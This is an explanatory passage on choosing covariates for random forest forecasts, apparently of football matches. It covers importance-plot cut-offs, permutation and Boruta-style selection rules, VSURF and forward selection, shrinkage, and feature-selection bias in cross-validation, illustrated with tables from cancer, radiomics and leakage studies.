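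Cutting a ranking of 21 covariates after the eighth gives 8 × 13 = 104 such pairs. Suppose all the scores have the same standard deviation, the eight upper covariates share one mean and the 13 lower ones share another. To guarantee that the same eight are chosen with 95 percent probability, the two means must be about 64 standard deviations apart. The required gap is this large because the guarantee covers every possible distribution. For normally distributed scores, the same sum over pairs requires a gap of only about 4.7 standard deviations. In a real plot, most pairs are further apart than the two bars beside the cut, so a smaller gap there can be enough.

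Conti and colleagues developed the condition for LIME and SHAP, which explain individual predictions and can give different explanations each time they run. To apply it to covariate selection, a forecaster needs the variances between samples of matches, not between random seeds. The scores of two similar ratings are also unlikely to be independent. If one rating gains splits that the other loses, the difference between their scores varies more than it would if the scores were independent.

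The theorem for the top *k* also treats *k* as fixed. A forecaster who cuts at a visible gap sets *k* from the same plot that ranks the covariates, so a new sample can change how many covariates are chosen as well as which ones.

### Low bars and useful covariates

Even a stable gap in importance may not separate the covariates that improve the forecast from those that don't. In a linear regression on *n* independent observations with error variance σ², estimating the coefficient of an extra covariate adds about σ²/*n* to the expected prediction error. Leaving out a covariate that is independent of the others raises the error by the variance it explains.

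Suppose a strong covariate explains variance equal to 10 percent of σ², and 13 weak ones explain 1 percent each. The ideal importance is 0.20σ² for the strong covariate and 0.02σ² for each weak one, so the weak ones look negligible in the plot. But together they explain 13 percent, more than the strong one. With 200 observations, estimating their coefficients adds 13/200, or 6.5 percent of σ², to the error, so keeping all 13 reduces it by a net 6.5 percent of σ². With 96 observations, estimation adds 13.5 percent, so dropping them is slightly better. The ideal importances are the same at both sample sizes, so a forecaster cannot tell from the gap whether to drop the weak covariates.

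Covariates with modest bars can still be informative. Ishwaran and Lu analysed the survival of 2,231 patients with heart failure, using 39 covariates. Blood urea nitrogen, exercise time and peak oxygen uptake had the highest importance, but several covariates with moderate scores, including sex, creatinine clearance and beta-blocker use, also had 95 percent intervals that excluded zero. A researcher who kept only the three covariates with the tallest bars would have dropped them. Ishwaran and Lu find the result for sex especially interesting because sex is often underappreciated as a predictor of heart failure.

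The football comparison does not show that removing covariates with low bars is harmless either. Groll and colleagues call the results of the forest with fixed mtry "clearly better" with more covariates, although the value of mtry also changed with the covariate list.

### The scree plot

Psychologists have long used a similar rule in factor analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements, such as answers to a questionnaire, by a few underlying factors. To decide how many factors to keep, the analyst computes eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each potential factor accounts for. In 1966 Raymond Cattell proposed plotting the eigenvalues in descending order and keeping the factors before the plot levels off. He compared the flat part to scree, the loose rock at the foot of a cliff.

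Random data produce a slope in a scree plot too. For 21 unrelated measurements, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the eigenvalues computed from a sample of 195 cases range from about 0.45 to 1.76. In 1965, John Horn proposed a remedy now called parallel analysis. The analyst generates random data sets of the same size, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average eigenvalue of the same rank in the random data. William Zwick and Wayne Velicer compared five rules on simulated data in 1986. Parallel analysis was among the most accurate, while the scree test was less accurate and its results varied more.

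A forecaster can't tell by looking at an importance plot how steeply the scores would fall if the covariates were only noise. They can find out by shuffling the values being forecast, growing a new forest and plotting its scores. Some formal selection rules work this way.

### When the eye is good enough

If the gap is large compared with the variation between samples, choosing covariates by eye will give the same result as using a formal rule. The gap after the two leading covariates in the Boston data may be that large. Before growing the forest, Ehrlinger saw in scatter plots that both were strongly related to house prices. The advice to look at these two first is also a modest use of the gap, because the other 11 covariates stay in the forest.

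An unstable list does less harm if the forecaster only wants good predictions. Covariates on either side of a cut may carry similar information, so swapping them may hardly change the forecast. Okun and Priisalu's results are consistent with this, since their forests differed more in their rankings than in their accuracy. This reasoning does not justify conclusions about which covariates matter in football, or cuts that remove every covariate measuring the same attribute.

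A forecaster who wants to use the gap can at least redraw the plot on resampled data, leaving out whole tournaments at a time if matches within a tournament depend on each other. If the gap moves from after the eighth bar to after the fifth or the eleventh, the original list of eight covariates is one of several that the data support about equally well.

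## Explicit selection rules and what fewer covariates do for accuracy

An explicit selection rule sets the cutoff by calculation, so two forecasters with the same importance scores will keep the same covariates. Some rules are designed to find every covariate related to the outcome, and others to find the smallest set that predicts as well as possible.

These aims conflict when covariates overlap. If two ratings of team strength are nearly identical, a researcher studying which covariates are associated with winning should keep both, while a forecaster needs only one. There may also be more than one smallest set. Velthoen, Cai and Jongbloed (2020), in *Interpretable random forest models through forward variable selection*, note that when two covariates contain the same information, including either one gives the same expected error.

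### Finding relevant covariates from noise scores

The simplest rule is to keep only the covariates whose scores exceed the absolute value of the most negative score. Noise covariates score around zero, so a score of −0.010 suggests that another noise covariate could reach 0.010 by chance. Strobl, Malley and Tutz recommend this rule in their introduction to recursive partitioning.

The table applies it to eight made-up scores. The last two columns belong to a different rule, explained below.

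| Covariate | Importance | Shuffles (of 99) with at least this score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ranking | 0.090 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Market value | 0.062 | 0 | 0.01 |
| GDP per capita | 0.021 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Host | 0.012 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Coach's age | 0.008 | 17 | 0.18 |
| Players at foreign clubs | 0.003 | 33 | 0.34 |
| Population | −0.004 | 70 | 0.71 |
| Length of country's name | −0.010 | 91 | 0.92 |

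The most negative score is −0.010, so the threshold is 0.010 and the rule keeps the first four covariates. Someone looking for a gap in the bar plot would probably keep only two. The rule's threshold depends on a single score, so if another random seed gave name length a score of −0.013, the rule would drop the host indicator even though its own score had not changed.

The rule also often keeps noise covariates. Suppose their scores are independent and symmetric around zero. The score furthest from zero is then as likely to be positive as negative, and if it is positive, it exceeds the threshold. The rule therefore keeps at least one noise covariate half the time, however many there are. Real noise scores are not symmetric, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

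Altmann and colleagues proposed a better measure of noise in 2010:

1. Shuffle the outcomes across the observations and leave the covariates as they are.
2. Grow a new forest and compute every covariate's importance.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 99.
4. For each covariate, count the shuffles in which it scored at least as high as it did with the real outcomes. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second to get a p-value.

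At the 5 percent level, this rule keeps the same four covariates in the example. The host indicator has a lower p-value than GDP per capita despite its lower score, because a covariate with few possible cut-points rarely gets a high score by chance. The rule accounts for this by comparing each covariate's score with its own noise scores.

Each noise covariate still has a 5 percent chance of passing, so with 13 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 49 percent. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) describes a stricter version, which records only the largest score in each shuffle and takes the threshold from those maxima. If 95 percent of the maxima in the example were below 0.025, only world ranking and market value would pass. This version has only about a 5 percent chance of keeping any covariate when all of them are noise, but it misses more covariates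 that are only weakly predictive.

Shuffling the outcomes also removes their real relations with the covariates, so the noise scores come from forests in which no covariate is informative. When some covariates are informative, the uninformative ones compete with them for splits, and their scores may vary by a different amount. In football, shuffling individual rows also breaks up the luck that a team's matches in one tournament share, so the noise scores are too small and the rule keeps too many covariates. Exchanging covariate values between whole team records would avoid this.

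### Finding relevant covariates with shuffled copies

Boruta, which Kursa and Rudnicki published as an R package in 2010, leaves the outcomes alone and adds artificial noise covariates:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every covariate to the data, so that 21 covariates become 42.
2. Grow a forest and give a hit to each original covariate that scores higher than the best shuffled copy.
3. Repeat with new shuffled copies.
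4. Confirm covariates with significantly more hits than coin tosses would give, and reject those with significantly fewer. Continue with the undecided ones.

Every round uses the same matches, so a noise covariate that happens to fit them has the same advantage each time, and more rounds don't expose it. This makes 16 hits in 20 rounds weaker evidence than it would be if the rounds were independent, like tosses of a fair coin, which gives 16 or more heads in 20 tosses only 0.6 percent of the time. If noise covariates and shuffled copies have the same distribution of scores, Boruta will eventually confirm any noise covariate that scores above the median of the best of 21 copies. The probability of this is $1-0.5^{1/21}$, or about 3 percent, for each noise covariate.

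Hapfelmeier, Hornung and Haller test one covariate at a time in *Sequential Permutation Testing of Random Forest Variable Importance Measures* (2022 preprint, 2023 journal article). They shuffle the covariate's values, which leaves the other covariates' relation to the outcome intact, then grow a new forest and recompute the covariate's importance. They repeat this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the importance is at least as high as in the original data. Ordinary permutation importance shuffles the values only after the trees are grown, whereas this test also measures how high a noise covariate's importance can be when the trees can fit to it.

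Shuffling each of 21 covariates 500 times would require 10,500 forests. Hapfelmeier and colleagues reduce this number by stopping early. At the 5 percent level, for example, a covariate cannot become significant once 26 of its 500 shuffles have scored at least as high as the original. A more elaborate stopping rule needed an average of 35 to 37 shuffles for noise covariates in their simulations.

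The simulations used 1,000 data sets of 100 observations for each design. Noise covariates passed the test between 4.6 and 5.8 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent. In the design with ten covariates, five of them informative, the test almost always detected one with a strong effect but detected one with a U-shaped effect only 27 percent of the time. In a variant that takes less computation, growing just two forests and exchanging trees between them, noise covariates passed 18 to 27 percent of the time.

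Covariates that are merely correlated with an informative one also pass the test, so it may not shorten a list much. In data on 1,141 patients tested for COVID-19, Hapfelmeier and colleagues found 12 of 18 possible indicators significant. Borderline results can change with the random seed. The team ran the test 20 times, with 10,000 shuffles each time, on data about diabetes in 392 women, and skin fold thickness was significant in 18 of the runs.

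### Finding a small set that predicts well

In 2006, Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés published a backward elimination rule for selecting genes. It ranks the covariates once, then repeatedly removes the lowest-ranked fifth and fits a new forest to the rest until few are left. It then chooses the shortest list whose out-of-bag error is within one standard error of the lowest.

That tolerance is wide when data are scarce. With 195 matches and a success rate near one half, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, or seven matches. The football models with 21 and eight covariates differed by at most two correct predictions, so under the rule both lists would count as equally good, and a much shorter one might also qualify.

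Choosing the list with the lowest error, without a tolerance, tends to keep too many covariates. Velthoen and colleagues tested this on the procedure of Gregorutti and colleagues, which recomputes importance scores after removing each covariate. They simulated 25 covariates in five groups of five, with only three affecting the outcome, and samples of 500 to 2,500 observations. The procedure often found the three but systematically kept noise covariates too, and tended to keep more as the sample grew. A forest can limit the influence of a noise covariate, so adding one hardly changes the out-of-bag error, and a long list may have the lowest error by chance.

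VSURF, proposed by Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau-Malot in 2010, first removes noise and then compares models of different lengths:

1. Grow many forests, and compute the average and standard deviation of each covariate's importance over them.
2. Estimate a noise threshold from the standard deviations of the low-ranked covariates, and drop every covariate whose average is below it.
3. Fit a forest to the top covariate, another to the top two, and so on. Keep the shortest list with an out-of-bag error close to the lowest.
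4. Go through that list again from the top, and keep a covariate only if it lowers the error by more than a noise covariate typically would.

Step 3 gives a list for interpretation, which can still contain near-duplicates. Step 4 removes most of these to give a shorter list for prediction. The weakness is the noise threshold, because the standard deviations measure only how much forests grown on the same data differ. Growing more trees therefore lowers the threshold without adding information about the matches.

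Velthoen and colleagues propose forward selection, which starts with no covariates. At each step, they grow a forest for each remaining candidate, using that candidate and the covariates already chosen, and add the candidate whose forest has the lowest out-of-bag error. They measure error with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the RPS to numerical outcomes.

A test determines when to stop adding covariates. Suppose the rule has chosen world ranking and then national wealth from 21 candidates, which leaves 19. For each of the 19, it compares a forest that uses ranking and the candidate with one that also uses wealth. If wealth is useless, the forest with wealth should have the lower error about half the time. The rule keeps wealth only if that forest does better in at least 14 of the 19 comparisons. By chance, 19 coin tosses would give at least 14 heads 3.2 percent of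 the time.

In the simulations, this rule kept far fewer noise covariates than backward elimination, but in small samples it found fewer of the real covariates when they affected only the average outcome. The rule also can't accept a covariate that leaves fewer than five candidates, because four wins out of four would happen by chance 6.25 percent of the time. It can therefore never choose more than three covariates from a list of eight. The comparisons also share the same data, so a covariate that fits those data by luck may win nearly all of them.

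### Why forests often tolerate noise covariates

These rules can shorten the list of covariates without improving the forecast. A forest uses the best split among the covariates drawn, so when a draw includes both informative and noise covariates, it usually splits on an informative one. Splits on noise are more common deep in a tree, where, as Velthoen and colleagues point out, few observations are left to judge a split. But these splits differ between trees, so averaging the trees cancels much of their effect.

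This protection is weaker when few covariates are informative and mtry is small, because many draws then contain only noise covariates. Even when a draw includes a strong covariate, it may lose to a noise covariate. In *Targeting predictors in random forest regression*, Borup, Christensen and colleagues (2020) ran simulations in which every split could use any covariate. The probability of splitting on a strong covariate was only about one half when there were 100 observations, about one covariate in 20 was strong, and the signal explained at most a tenth of the outcome's variance.

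A forecaster can sometimes raise mtry, the number of covariates the forest considers at each split, instead of removing covariates. Milletich and colleagues simulated 250 observations with 1,000 covariates, two of them informative. Their conditional inference forest used an informative covariate in 9 percent of splits when it drew a subset at each split, and in all splits when it considered every covariate. Averaged over their regression simulations, considering every covariate raised this share from 28 to 42 percent, but it also increased the number of noise covariates the forests used at least once.

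Cutting covariates also makes the trees more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging them. The variance of a large forest is about the variance of a single tree times the correlation between trees. If cutting lowers the variance of a single tree by 10 percent but raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4, the variance of the forest rises by 20 percent. Borup and colleagues found this trade-off in their forecasts of US employment. With fewer covariates, single trees generally became more accurate, but their errors became more correlated, sharply so when only a few covariates remained.

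An ordinary linear regression has no such protection, because it estimates a coefficient for every covariate it is given. For *p* normally distributed covariates, *n* independent observations, error variance σ² and no intercept, its expected squared error on new data is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

With 195 observations, the error is 1.121σ² for 21 covariates and 1.043σ² for eight. Removing 13 pure noise covariates would therefore lower the error by 7 percent, or by 15 percent with 96 observations. These gains assume that the forecaster knows which 13 are noise.

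### Forecasts before and after cutting

Velthoen and colleagues applied forward selection to forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at seven Dutch weather stations. They used data from the warm half of each year from 2011 to 2019 and predicted the error of an existing weather model from 71 covariates, such as cloud cover and wind speed. For each station and each of six forecast horizons, they left out one year at a time, repeated the selection on the other eight years and predicted the year left out.

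The rule kept at most seven of the 71 covariates, or fewer than 10 percent. Forests with the short lists had about the same error as forests with all 71, and so did a standard linear method that meteorologists use. Because Velthoen and colleagues repeated the selection for each left-out year, this is good evidence that a forest can drop most of its covariates without losing accuracy, though it gives no sign that dropping them improves the forecasts. Each round also had more than 1,400 days of training data, far more than the number of matches a football forecaster has.

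Borup and colleagues did find improvements in economic forecasts. They used a lasso to select covariates and then grew a forest on those it kept. They selected from 100 candidates to forecast US employment, industrial production and inflation from 1985 to 2018, and from 14 to forecast the equity premium (the return on shares above the risk-free interest rate) from 1975 to 2017. Each forecast used only data from before its date. The table shows the mean squared error after selection divided by that of a forest with all the candidates, so values below 1 are improvements.

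| Outcome | Covariates kept | One month ahead | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 5 of 100 | 1.031 | 0.993 | 0.909 |
| Employment | 10 of 100 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.878 |
| Employment | 50 of 100 | 1.025 | 0.996 | 0.926 |
| Industrial production | 5 of 100 | 1.095 | 1.076 | 0.872 |
| Industrial production | 10 of 100 | 1.009 | 1.055 | 0.927 |
| Industrial production | 50 of 100 | 1.013 | 0.960 | 0.889 |
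| Inflation | 5 of 100 | 0.993 | 0.906 | 0.986 |
| Inflation | 10 of 100 | 0.986 | 0.922 | 0.984 |
| Inflation | 50 of 100 | 1.010 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| Equity premium | 2 of 14 | 1.011 | 1.099 | 1.056 |
| Equity premium | 5 of 14 | 0.979 | 1.015 | 0.941 |
| Equity premium | 10 of 14 | 1.005 | 0.991 | 0.955 |

One month ahead, selection made little difference, except that keeping only five covariates raised the error for industrial production by 9.5 percent. One year ahead, selection lowered the error in 11 of the 12 rows, by up to 12.8 percent. Borup and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker at long horizons, which makes it harder for a forest with many candidates to pick out the strong ones.

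They recommend keeping the best 10 to 30 percent of the candidates. They derived this range from the same forecast errors they report, so a forecaster could not have known it in advance. But for the one-year forecasts almost any amount of selection helped, so the gain there does not depend on picking the best number afterwards. Their trees were also shallow, with at most seven splits each, so every split on a noise covariate wasted a large share of the tree's splits. Forests with deeper trees may gain less from selection.

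### Two benchmarks from 2026

Milletich and colleagues' own conditional inference forest did well in their benchmark, which gave the top 5 to 100 covariates from each method to other prediction models. But cforest with marginal permutation importance, the method the football forecasters used, ranked only 14th of 17 methods in classification and 16th of 18 in regression. The two forests differ in more than their importance scores, so the scores may not explain the whole difference in performance.

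They also compared short lists with full ones on 15 classification data sets that had more than 100 covariates. Going from the top 100 to all covariates changed balanced accuracy, the average share of correct predictions over the classes, as follows:

| Prediction model | Change with all covariates |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.022 |
| Support vector machine | −0.058 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.075 |

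Nearest neighbours predicts a case from the most similar past cases and weights every covariate equally when judging similarity, so noise reduces its accuracy most. Logistic regression, a linear model, did slightly better without the cut, so selection doesn't always help linear models, probably because many weak covariates can help together. None of the prediction models compared was a forest.

In *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, Oh (2026) tests a new forward selection rule called TOP-Gain. It scores a candidate by how much it raises the out-of-bag probability of each observation's true class, and counts any decrease as zero. If a candidate changes three probabilities by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.03, the ordinary average gain is 0.02 and the truncated gain is 0.03. Most changes from adding one covariate are noise. Counting decreases as zero removes about two thirds of the noise variance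 for observations the covariate doesn't really affect. But even a useless covariate gets a positive score, so the forecaster has to decide separately how many covariates to keep.

Oh compared 15 selection methods on 26 classification data sets, using cross-validation and lists of 5 to 20 covariates, and then repeated most of the comparison on 24 other data sets. The table shows six of the methods. AUC measures how well a model separates the classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Stability is 1 if a method chooses the same covariates from every training part and about 0 if its choices overlap no more than they would by chance.

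| Method | AUC, 26 data sets | Stability | AUC, 24 data sets | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP-Gain | 0.869 | 0.51 | 0.807 | 0.44 |
| VSURF | 0.866 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Permutation importance | 0.862 | 0.52 | 0.788 | 0.39 |
| Backward elimination, one ranking | 0.860 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Backward elimination, scores recomputed | 0.860 | 0.78 | 0.796 | 0.66 |
| Boruta | 0.845 | 0.83 | 0.775 | 0.66 |

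TOP-Gain did significantly better than every other method except VSURF, which needed 21 times as much computing time on one processor core. But the gains are modest. Taking the top covariates from one permutation ranking lowered AUC by 0.007 on the first group of data sets and 0.019 on the second. The most accurate rule was also one of the least stable, so a list of covariates that changes with the sample can still predict well.

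Boruta's accuracy was low partly because the test used only the first 5 to 20 covariates in Boruta's ranking, whereas the method is designed to find all the relevant ones. Oh did not include a forest with all the covariates, so the benchmark shows which selection method works best but not whether dropping covariates helps.

### Shrinkage and prior knowledge

A forecaster can also keep all the covariates and limit how much each can influence the forecast. Lasso and ridge regression choose coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise the squared error plus a penalty:

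$$\text{lasso: } \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| \qquad\qquad \text{ridge: } \lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2 .$$

If the covariates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, while ridge multiplies each by the same factor. Suppose the unpenalised coefficients are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.03. A lasso that subtracts 0.05 gives 0.35, 0.05 and 0, and a ridge penalty that multiplies by 0.8 gives 0.32, 0.08 and 0.024. The lasso suits problems with a few strong covariates, and ridge suits those with many weak ones. When ratings are nearly identical, ridge divides the effect between them, while the lasso tends to pick one almost arbitrarily.

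Shrinkage requires less from the data than a free search because the forecaster tunes only one number, λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, instead of choosing among about 2.1 million subsets of 21 covariates. The forecaster should tune λ using only the training data.

A lasso used to choose covariates for a forest can miss a covariate whose effect is not linear. Borup and colleagues therefore repeated their selection with squared and cubed covariates added. The results were similar, with some improvement in forecasts one month ahead.

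Prior knowledge can shorten the list of covariates without using the outcomes. A football forecaster might decide in advance to use bookmakers' odds, one rating of the players and a host indicator, because each has a plausible reason to matter. Choosing in advance can also keep a covariate such as host status, which applies to too few teams for any importance score to measure its value reliably. The forecaster can also average several similar ratings into one without using the goals scored.

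Prior knowledge may come from the same matches. A forecaster who includes the coach's nationality because they remember that Greece won in 2004 with a German coach has used the outcome of that tournament. Choices based on other competitions, or on research that did not use these matches, are safer.

An explicit rule is also easier to check than a visual cut, because a program can repeat it on any part of the data. But if the forecaster applies VSURF or a permutation test once to all 195 matches, an accuracy estimate from those matches can still be too favourable, because they influenced the choice of covariates.

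## Choosing covariates on the data used for evaluation

Feature-selection bias is the error in an accuracy estimate that arises because the forecaster chose the covariates with the evaluation data. If $\hat e$ is a model's estimated prediction error and $e$ is its true average error on new cases, the bias is

$$E[\hat e-e],$$

averaged over all the data sets the forecaster might have had. A negative value means that the model looks better than it is. The bias belongs to the estimate, so a forecaster who happens to pick the best possible covariates can still report an accuracy that is too high.

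Ordinary overfitting is a fault in the model itself, and cross-validation exposes it because a model that has fitted accidents of the training data predicts the held-out data badly. But cross-validation misses feature-selection bias if the held-out data were used to choose the covariates. Split-selection bias, a tree's tendency to split on covariates with many cut-points, changes which covariates rank highly even if nobody estimates the model's accuracy. Unrepresentative sampling is a separate problem, because even a flawless cross-validation on the past five tournaments will be misleading if the next one differs from them.

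### How held-out data lose their independence

Suppose a forecaster has the results of four matches, each a win or a loss, and 16 noise covariates that each predict a win or a loss for every match. The covariates cover all 16 possible combinations of four predictions, so exactly one covariate agrees with all four results. If the forecaster picks that covariate and then holds out each match in turn, it predicts every held-out match correctly, and the estimated error is zero even though the true error on a fifth match is 50 percent.

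Now suppose the forecaster repeats the choice for each held-out match, using only the other three. Two lists agree with those three results but give opposite marks for the held-out match. The forecaster has no reason to prefer either, so the expected error is 50 percent, which is correct.

The same thing happens with larger samples and weaker coincidences. Divide the data into equal parts, let $S_k$ be a covariate's association with the outcome in part *k*, and let *S* be the average over all parts. For a noise covariate no part is special, so

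$$E[S_k\mid S=s]=s .$$

If the forecaster keeps a noise covariate because it has an association of *s* with the target in the full data, its association in each held-out part is also *s* on average. If the forecaster instead chooses covariates using only the other parts, and the parts are independent, the noise covariate's expected association in the held-out part is zero.

Covariates with real effects also contribute to the bias. Among several weak ones, the forecaster tends to keep those whose effects happened to look strongest in the available matches, and those effects look just as strong when the same matches are used for testing.

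In the football forecasters' comparison of 21 covariates with eight, only the shorter list depended on the importance ranking, so any bias from the ranking favours that list.

### Predicting from 5,000 noise covariates

A well-known textbook demonstration shows how large the bias can be. It has 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 normally distributed covariates unrelated to the class, so the true error of any classifier is 50 percent. The analyst first picks the 100 covariates most correlated with the class over all 50 cases. Using only those 100, the analyst then applies a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each case the class of the most similar training case. Over 50 simulated data sets, the rule's cross-validated error averaged 3 percent.

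In 50 cases, the correlation of a noise covariate with the class has a standard deviation of about 1/7. By chance, about 100 of 5,000 such covariates have a correlation above 0.29, and those 100 average about 0.34. In the textbook's example, the chosen covariates still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the class in a random ten of the cases, the size of one fold in fivefold cross-validation.

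Each of these correlations would be of little use alone, but the nearest-neighbour rule combines 100 covariates. If a covariate has variance 1 and correlates at *r* with the class, the squared difference between two cases averages $2(1-r^2)$ when they belong to the same class and $2(1+r^2)$ when they don't. With *r* = 0.34 and 100 covariates, the squared distance averages about 177 within a class and 223 between classes. The nearest case is therefore nearly always in the same class, although the covariates contain no information about the class of new cases.

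When the analyst chooses the 100 covariates in each round without using the held-out cases, the correlations between those covariates and the class in the held-out cases average about zero. A companion simulation used 20 cases and 500 noise covariates, and classified each case by a single cut on the best covariate. When the analyst chose both the covariate and the cut-point within each training part, the cross-validated error averaged about 50 percent. In one data set, the best cut on one covariate classified all four held-out cases correctly when it was chosen from the full data, but misclassified two of them when it was chosen from the training cases alone. Cross-validation can therefore work with very many noise covariates if each round repeats every step that uses the outcomes.

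### Two cancer data sets

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found the same mistake in published research. They call it "selection bias", a term that elsewhere often means unrepresentative sampling. Another team had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue samples with at least 90 percent accuracy. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two of that team's data sets:

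- The colon data contain 62 tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with measurements of 2,000 genes.
- The leukaemia data contain 72 samples, 47 of one type of acute leukaemia and 25 of another, with measurements of 7,129 genes.

In one analysis they used Fisher's linear discriminant, which classifies a sample by a weighted sum of its gene measurements. They added one gene at a time, guided by the leave-one-out error, which is measured by holding out each sample in turn. In the other analysis they used a support vector machine with a linear boundary. They started with all the genes and eliminated them step by step according to their weights in the fitted boundary.

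They also applied the support vector machine to 20 versions of the colon data with shuffled tissue labels, so that no gene had any real relation to the labels. The table compares the leave-one-out error obtained during the selection with the error from a tenfold cross-validation that repeated the selection in every round.

| Data | Method | Genes kept | Error without repeating the selection | Error with selection repeated |
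|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | Fisher | 3 | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | Fisher | 3 | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon, labels shuffled | Support vector machine | 8 | about 10% | 40–45% |
| Colon, labels shuffled | Support vector machine | 128 | close to 0% | 40–45% |

The 15 percent for the colon data applies to lists of eight or more genes. The corrected figures for Fisher's method may still be slightly too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan saved computing time by first using all the samples to cut each data set to 400 genes. The shuffled data give the clearest result, since the right answer is known. Guessing tumour and normal in the proportions 40 to 22 would be wrong 46 percent of the time, which is close to the corrected estimates for the shuffled data.

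For the support vector machine, Ambroise and McLachlan also checked the estimates against separate test samples. They split the colon data 50 times into 31 samples for choosing genes and fitting the model, and 31 for testing. The lowest test error was 17.5 percent, with 26 genes. Tenfold cross-validation with the selection repeated in each fold came close to the test error, while the uncorrected estimate was far too low. For the leukaemia data, which they split into 38 and 34 samples, the bias was only about five percentage points, because the two types of leukaemia are easier to tell apart.

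The bias also depends on how often the model is wrong on new data. Six of the colon samples had doubtful labels, and when Ambroise and McLachlan removed them, the estimated bias fell almost to zero. A model that classifies nearly every new sample correctly can't look much better than it is. There is far more room for bias in football forecasts, since the bookmakers predicted only about half of the outcomes correctly.

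Splitting the data after the selection does not remove the bias, however many splits are averaged, because every test sample has already been used in the selection. The earlier team chose its three genes using all the samples, then averaged the test error over 200 random splits. With 95 percent of the samples used for training, it reported errors of 10.7 percent for colon and zero for leukaemia. The corrected estimates were about 15 and 5 percent.

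### Ten radiomics data sets

In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, Demircioğlu (2021) measured how the bias varies across ten public data sets from radiomics, a field that extracts hundreds or thousands of measurements from medical images. The study combined seven selection methods, each choosing between one and 32 covariates, with six classifiers and a baseline that always predicted the more common class. For each data set, the table gives the best AUC when selection came before tenfold cross-validation and the best AUC when selection was repeated within each fold.

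| Tumour | Patients | Covariates | AUC, selection first | AUC, selection repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 100 | 7,105 | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.15 |
| Brain (glioma) | 51 | 396 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.11 |
| Lung | 183 | 1,004 | 0.770 | 0.621 | 0.15 |
| Head and neck | 273 | 1,322 | 0.765 | 0.678 | 0.09 |
| Lung | 211 | 1,004 | 0.855 | 0.725 | 0.13 |
| Lung | 293 | 1,004 | 0.765 | 0.636 | 0.13 |
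| Lung | 91 | 242 | 0.872 | 0.811 | 0.06 |
| Thyroid | 768 | 940 | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.07 |
| Prostate | 260 | 264 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.02 |
| Lung | 262 | 117 | 0.687 | 0.646 | 0.04 |

Selecting covariates first raised the AUC on all ten data sets, by 0.09 on average. On the prostate data in the first row, it made an imperfect model look perfect. The team that first published those data reported an AUC of 0.88, close to the result when selection was repeated.

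The rows are ordered from the fewest patients per covariate to the most, and the bias tends to shrink as that number rises (correlation −0.72). In the last row, the only one with more patients than covariates, the difference in AUC was not statistically significant, and accuracy was slightly lower with selection first. But the trend rests on ten data sets, three of them from one study, and the football data have about nine matches per covariate, well outside the range in the table. A football forecaster therefore cannot use the trend to estimate the size of the bias.

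Repeating the selection has a drawback, because each round chooses covariates using fewer cases than the final model will have. Demircioğlu cites an experiment by Refaeilzadeh and colleagues on simulated data with few covariates, in which both procedures were biased by up to 7 percent and did not differ significantly. This objection is reasonable when there are few candidate covariates, but it cannot explain a gap of 0.15 in AUC.

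Both columns may also be too high because each reports the best of many combinations. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, estimated this separate bias at up to 0.13 in AUC on average over 32 radiomics data sets, even with selection repeated in every fold.

### Leakage in published research

Choosing covariates on the evaluation data is one form of leakage, in which information that a forecaster would not have about new cases gets into the model or its evaluation. Other forms include testing on the training data and putting copies of the same case in both parts. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects surveys of such errors from many fields. Nine of these surveys state how many papers they examined:

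| Field | Papers examined | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (2012) | 71 | 27 |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 |
| Satellite imaging | 17 | 17 |
| Mapping of nerve fibres | 4 | 2 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Medicine (2021) | 24 | 21 |
| Radiology | 62 | 62 |
| IT operations | 9 | 3 |

Together the surveys found problems in 244 of 416 papers, or 59 percent. This percentage is not an estimate for science as a whole, because the surveys looked for different errors and some covered a narrow topic. The totals also do not show how often the error was in choosing covariates, or how much it changed the results.

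Readers often cannot tell whether a paper contains the mistake. Demircioğlu lists 13 radiomics studies that do not make clear whether selection came before cross-validation or within it. Researchers still need the warning. *Crohn's disease*, a 2026 review that covers AI on medical images, advises them to keep covariate selection strictly within the cross-validation loop.

### Out-of-bag error after selection

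A random forest's out-of-bag error protects against bias from the covariate choices made while growing each tree. The algorithm selects the covariates for a tree's splits using only that tree's sample, which excludes its out-of-bag cases.

The protection fails when a first forest chooses the covariates for a second, because the first forest's importance ranking uses every match. When the second forest predicts a match out of bag, its trees have not trained on that match, but their covariates were chosen using data that included it.

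In the example with four matches and 16 covariates, the second forest would have only the covariate that agreed with all four results. Any tree that trains on at least one win and one loss can learn to predict results from that covariate, and it then predicts its out-of-bag matches correctly. The out-of-bag error would be zero, as in the faulty cross-validation, but the true error would still be 50 percent.

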